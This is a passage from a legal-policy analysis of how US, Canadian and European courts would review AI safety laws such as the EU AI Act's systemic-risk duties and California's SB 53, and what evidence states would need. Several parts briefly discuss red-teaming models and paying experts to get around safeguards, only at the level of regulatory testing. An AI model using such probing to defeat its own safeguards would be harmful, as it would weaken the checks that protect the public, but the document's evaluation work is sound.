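EU law also includes the precautionary principle, which the Court of Justice applied to electronic cigarettes in Pillbox 38 v. Secretary of State for Health (2016). A 2014 directive limited the nicotine in e-cigarette liquid, banned most cross-border advertising, and required companies to notify authorities six months before selling a new product. Pillbox 38, which sold e-cigarettes under the name Totally Wicked, argued that the directive was disproportionate because e-cigarettes were safer than tobacco.

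Scientists disagreed about the risks. The Court held that when studies are inconclusive but harm to health remains likely if the risk is real, legislators may take protective measures before the danger is fully apparent. It also reviewed the directive leniently, asking whether the rules were manifestly inappropriate.

Uncertainty therefore helped the legislature, whereas in Playboy it had counted against the government. But Pillbox 38 had relied on its freedom to do business and its property rights, which get weaker protection than expression. In Philip Morris Brands, decided the same day, the Court did consider freedom of expression, and it upheld a ban on certain claims on tobacco packets even when the claims were true.

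The precautionary principle has limits. In Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002), a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed but said that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk and need a scientific assessment, even an incomplete one. A bare claim that a future model might end civilisation would not meet this standard, but a trial with amateurs, like the one suggested earlier, would be a reasonable start.

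### The AI Act's systemic-risk duties

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider may try to show that its model does not pose such risks despite its size. Otherwise it must:

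- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

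A code of practice from July 2025 gives providers one way to comply. Its signatories promise not to release a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves. Signing is voluntary, but Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Most of these duties should survive a proportionality review. Testing a model and securing its weights restrict little expression, and incident reports go to regulators, so they compel less public speech than California's frameworks do. The duty to reduce risks is the most vulnerable to challenge, because a provider may have to make its model refuse certain questions. A developer might propose liability as a less restrictive alternative. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. The EU could respond that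 compensating victims after a catastrophe doesn't prevent it.

The developer's best argument under Animal Defenders is that EU legislators examined the systemic-risk category for general-purpose models less thoroughly than Britain had examined its advertising ban. The Commission's 2021 proposal and its impact assessment contained no systemic-risk duties for these models, and negotiators added the category late, in 2023. The EU could reply that the category responds to models that barely existed in 2021, and that the Act lets a provider contest its classification.

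The two-month period for challenging the Act directly ended in 2024. A developer can still challenge its validity when appealing against a fine or a recall order, or ask a national court to refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### One release bar under three systems

Suppose a law requires developers to test each frontier model before release and bans the release of any model that gives an amateur substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, unless safeguards reliably block that help. As in the earlier example, the ban would stop 80 of every 100 attempted attacks. A developer proposes prosecution and DNA screening instead. The table shows how the likely result depends on what the state can prove about those measures. The entries are predictions based on the cases and assume strict scrutiny in the United States.

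| Attacks the milder measures would stop | United States | Canada | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79, with good evidence | State wins under Ashcroft's wording, though Brown favours the developer | Developer has a fair argument that 79 achieves the goal in a real and substantial way | State probably wins if the legislature considered the alternative carefully |
| Somewhere between 50 and 100 | State loses, because it has the burden of proof | State has a fair chance if it explains its choice and withholds nothing | State probably wins under the precautionary principle |
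| 87.5, with good evidence | State loses | State probably loses | State probably loses in Luxembourg, less certainly in Strasbourg |

The second row matters most because precise figures are unlikely to exist. In that situation, an American judge has to rule for the developer, while a Canadian judge can accept a reasoned inference and a European judge may treat the uncertainty as a reason for caution. The first row shows that Canadian law can also be harder on a government, because a court may strike down a law that works only slightly better than a milder measure.

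The final Oakes step matters if foreign developers would publish comparable weights four months later. The government could prove that no other measure provides those four months of protection and still lose at that step if people gained little from the delay while researchers and businesses lost a valuable tool. A European court could weigh the same losses.

The systems also differ on who should decide each case. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft US bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Leaving that decision to a judge fits the American distrust of prior restraints. The European Court of Human Rights permits prior restraints but said in Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom (1991) that they need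 the most careful scrutiny. A general European rule against releasing models that fail the test could survive without a court hearing for each model, though a developer would need a prompt way to contest the test result.

Under section 33 of the Charter, Canada's Parliament can declare that a law operates despite the right to free expression, for up to five years at a time. Neither the US Congress nor the EU has this power, and the federal Parliament has never used it. If Parliament made such a declaration for a law barring a model's release, a developer could not use that right to stop the law until the declaration expired, however good the less restrictive alternative it proposed.

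## The evidence each kind of duty would need

The fullest American guidance on the evidence a government needs comes from a dispute over a cable television law that reached the Supreme Court twice. In 1994 the Court found the government's evidence incomplete and sent the case back. In 1997 it upheld the law on a more complete record.

### The cable television record

In 1992 Congress required most cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, which could take up to a third of the channels on larger systems. Cable companies competed with these stations for advertising, and Congress feared that they would drop the stations and that many stations would then fail. About 40% of households had no cable and relied on broadcasts. Cable companies and cable channels sued, arguing that the law interfered with their choice of programmes.

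In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court treated the rules requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. Congress had held three years of hearings and found that local broadcasting would be "seriously jeopardized" without the law. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices on this point, agreed that courts owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", but said Congress still had to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. The record contained no evidence that stations had gone bankrupt or lost serious revenue after cable companies dropped them, and no measure of how much cable programming the rules displaced. The trial court had also made no findings on less restrictive alternatives. Justice Stevens would have upheld the law at once, but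 he cast the fifth vote to send the case back.

The parties in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* spent another 18 months gathering evidence. According to the 1997 opinion, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year before the law passed. The rules had added stations on 5,880 channels, about 1.2% of the national total, and 94.5% of cable systems had not had to drop anything. Judge Stanley Sporkin wrote in 1995 that much of the evidence that the burden was small came from the challengers' own expert.

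In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy repeated that the government did not have to choose the least intrusive means, but he still went through the challengers' alternatives.

| Alternative | Main reason the Court rejected it | Support for that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower carriage rules | Would cover only 14% of the stations the law had added | A figure both sides accepted |
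| A switch between cable and an antenna | Technical faults, and few people used it | Surveys, engineers and the cable industry's own statements |
| Channels for rent at regulated prices | Small stations would struggle to pay | Congressional reports |
| Subsidies for weak stations | No scheme to assess, and officials might have to judge programmes | Reasoning |
| Antitrust suits or complaints to a regulator | Too slow and expensive for small stations | Testimony and stations' experience |

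Sporkin rejected the subsidies partly because the challengers gave no details and so had not suggested an alternative "which this Court can test". A state could make the same objection if a developer proposes "incentives" without saying who would pay whom for what.

The antenna switch resembles blocking on request in Playboy, because in both cases people could have solved the problem at home and few did. In Playboy the government lost because subscribers might not have known about blocking. But after several years of mandatory consumer education about the switch, only 11.7% of cable-connected sets had an antenna and a switch, and only 38% of the households with a switch had ever used it. Engineers could explain why so few people used it, and the cable industry's trade association had called it unworkable. The lower standard of scrutiny also helped the government, but a state defending an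 AI law should note that the government could explain the low numbers.

### How far courts defer to predictions

The cable companies had good evidence too. While no carriage rules were in force, only 31 broadcast stations closed and 263 opened. Kennedy replied that the question was whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable, not whether it was correct, and that Congress did not have to wait for all the harm to occur. Sporkin thought the disagreement between experts supported the government, since it suggested that Congress had substantial evidence for its view. Under strict scrutiny, the government lost Playboy because of a similar disagreement.

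Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, complained that the majority never connected its national totals to particular markets or to what people watched. Her criticism is reasonable because losing a station hardly anyone watches does little harm in a city with a dozen others. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by giving a report about a spam campaign the same weight as one about a pathogen.

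A state can't count on the deference *Turner* gave Congress if its law faces strict scrutiny. Justice Stevens wrote in *Turner* that the task would have been "quite different" if the cable law had regulated content. In *Brown*, Justice Scalia refused to let California rely on *Turner* because its video-game law did regulate content. Justice Kennedy also based deference partly on Congress's ability to gather and weigh large amounts of data, which a state legislature with a smaller staff may find harder to claim.

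The 1997 vote also shows the value of stating more than one goal. Justice Breyer, who supplied the fifth vote, upheld the law because it preserved a range of programmes for people without cable. He did not accept promoting fair competition as a justification. If Congress had named only that goal, the Court might have struck down the law.

### What AI legislatures have compiled

Most of the findings in SB 53 describe the benefits and harms AI could bring. Only the finding that voluntary reporting is patchy compares the mandate with a milder option, and the legislature concluded from it that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. But in 1994 the Supreme Court wanted the evidence behind Congress's findings as well as the findings. The California legislature did not name any developer that had published too little, and it did not compare frameworks with liability, prosecution or confidential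 reporting.

The findings draw on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047. The group recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, without taking a position on any bill. It relied partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had learned about the harms of their products from internal research that the public didn't see.

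That history is evidence against relying on companies to volunteer bad news, though it doesn't show that AI developers behave the same way. It also gives developers an argument for liability as a less restrictive alternative, because lawsuits made many of the tobacco companies' documents public. The state could answer that the documents came out in the 1990s, decades after much of the research.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, offers stronger evidence about the danger than about the alternatives. It reviews what models can do and how they might cause harm, but makes no policy recommendations. The experts found limited evidence on how well safeguards work in practice, and warned that tests before release may not predict how a model behaves afterwards. A state could cite this as a reason not to trust voluntary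 safeguards, but a developer could reply that the same uncertainty applies to safeguards the state requires. Although the report appeared after SB 53 became law, California could still use it, because the Court in *Turner* considered evidence that the parties gathered after Congress had acted.

New York's lawyers could use much of California's evidence, because the RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. In Renton v. Playtime Theatres (1986), the Supreme Court let a city rely on Seattle's experience when it restricted where adult cinemas could open. New York would still need its own evidence where its law differs, for instance to justify its shorter deadline for incident reports.

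### Five duties compared

The entries in this table are analysis, not holdings. They assume that each alternative is one the court is willing to consider.

| Duty | Likely scrutiny | Strongest alternative | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Zauderer or Central Hudson for facts; possibly strict for risk predictions | Publishing whatever policy the company already has, in its own words | What developers disclosed before and after the law, compared with developers outside it |
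| Report incidents | Zauderer or Central Hudson; less certain for customers' misuse | Voluntary, confidential reports | Incidents known from other sources that developers did not disclose |
| Hire an independent auditor | Rational basis or intermediate, unless the audit puts pressure on what a model says | Audits that companies arrange themselves | Problems that independent auditors found and companies' own auditors missed |
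| Secure private weights | Rational basis, or intermediate at most | Each company's own security policy | Attempted thefts by hired testers |
| Withhold a model that fails a test | Intermediate if the test measures actions; probably strict if it judges answers | Release with safeguards, supported by DNA screening and prosecution | Trials that test the safeguarded model as well as the unprotected one |

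**Publishing a framework.** A state would need to show that the law led developers to disclose more, since disclosure might have increased anyway. Suppose covered developers addressed 60% of the required topics before the law and 90% after it, while developers outside the law went from 50% to 70%. The law then seems to account for about 10 points of the covered developers' 30-point increase, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same pace. (The figures in these examples are invented.) Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to ask for facts rather than judgments. If a law asks for both, the state should measure factual topics separately from predictions, because separate figures would help it keep the factual duties if a court struck down the rest.

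**Reporting incidents.** A developer could point to aviation, where pilots send confidential reports of safety problems to a voluntary system run by NASA. The state could answer that aviation also has mandatory reporting of accidents. To show that voluntary reports miss too much, it could compare them with reports from victims. Suppose victims report 20 incidents, developers voluntarily disclose 12, and eight incidents are on both lists. If developers disclosed the same share of all incidents as they did of those victims reported (40%), there were about 30 incidents in all (12 divided by 0.4), and developers did not disclose 18 of them. The true total is probably higher, because a developer is more likely to disclose an incident when the victim already knows about it.

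**Hiring an auditor.** The best evidence on audits comes from an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, described in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

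The experiment supports independent audits over audits that companies arrange themselves, but developers could also use it against Illinois. The state bars financial interests between auditor and developer, yet the developer still hires the auditor, so a developer could argue that the required audit adds little to a voluntary one. The state would have a better answer if it assigned the auditors.

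**Securing weights.** The state needs the least evidence here because this duty burdens hardly any speech. If a court asked for a comparison, the state could hire testers to try to copy a harmless decoy file from developers that follow the required controls and from those that follow only their own. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which lists 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security, would help the state design the test. The state should keep the detailed results from the public but show them to the judge, given what happened when Canada withheld its tobacco study.

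**Withholding a model.** The trial suggested earlier, of amateurs with and without the model, shows whether the danger is real. It doesn't show whether safeguards would deal with it, so the trial needs a third group. Suppose each group has 200 people working on a harmless stand-in for a pathogen:

| Tools | Number who succeed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search only | 4 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 |
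| Model with safeguards | 6 |

The trial gives the state strong evidence that the unprotected model is dangerous. But the case for withholding the safeguarded model rests on the difference between four people and six, which could easily be due to chance. If the true success rates were 2% and 3%, the state would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A legislature might be able to rely on a reasonable prediction in place of that evidence under intermediate scrutiny, as Congress did in *Turner*, but probably not under strict scrutiny.

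The state could make a stronger case by paying experts to attack the safeguards. If the experts find a reliable way around them, an attacker can use the model as if it had no safeguards, and the relevant comparison is between four people and 20. The state would then have to show that the developer couldn't fix the weakness promptly, and that DNA screening and prosecution would miss enough of the remaining attackers to justify the ban.

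### Keeping the evidence current

Even a good record goes out of date. Sporkin cited a forecast that the average household's choice of cable channels would grow from 59 in 1996 to 180 in 2003, which would make the carriage rules less burdensome. Cablevision (2010) argued that the facts behind the *Turner* decisions had "evaporated" because cable now faced vibrant competition. The government opposed Supreme Court review in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, and the Court declined to hear the case.

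The refusal left the law in place without settling whether old evidence was still good enough. It offers states little reassurance, because AI changes faster than cable television did and the Court in Ashcroft was worried by a record only five years old.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year and recommend changes, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries of reported incidents. These reports will help show whether the law covers the right companies and what has gone wrong. Neither agency has to assess whether a less restrictive law would work as well, but the legislature could add that requirement with little extra work.

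A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. If developers halve the computing needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, far below the threshold. The legislature could let an agency revise the number, but courts might then defer somewhat less. Kennedy noted in *Turner* that courts defer more to Congress's predictions than to an administrative agency's. Alternatively, the agency could recommend a new threshold with its evidence and leave the vote to the legislature, as California does, though the legislature may be slow to act.

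An independent commission could compare the law with its alternatives more credibly than the officials who enforce it. But the government would be paying for evidence that a developer could use against the law. In *Ashcroft*, the challengers relied on the scores of a commission that Congress had created. A divided commission would also be a problem under strict scrutiny, because the developer would quote the members who did not support the law and argue that the state had not met its burden of proof. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state could rely on the members who did support it, as the government relied on its experts in *Turner*.

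The legislature can reduce this risk by telling the commission exactly which goal to measure and having it test both the law and the alternatives. It should also require itself to answer each report in writing. If the commission finds that safeguards now work as well as withholding a model, the legislature can replace the ban with a duty to use those safeguards. If it keeps the ban without explaining why, a judge is likely to trust the commission's report more than the findings the legislature made when it passed the law.
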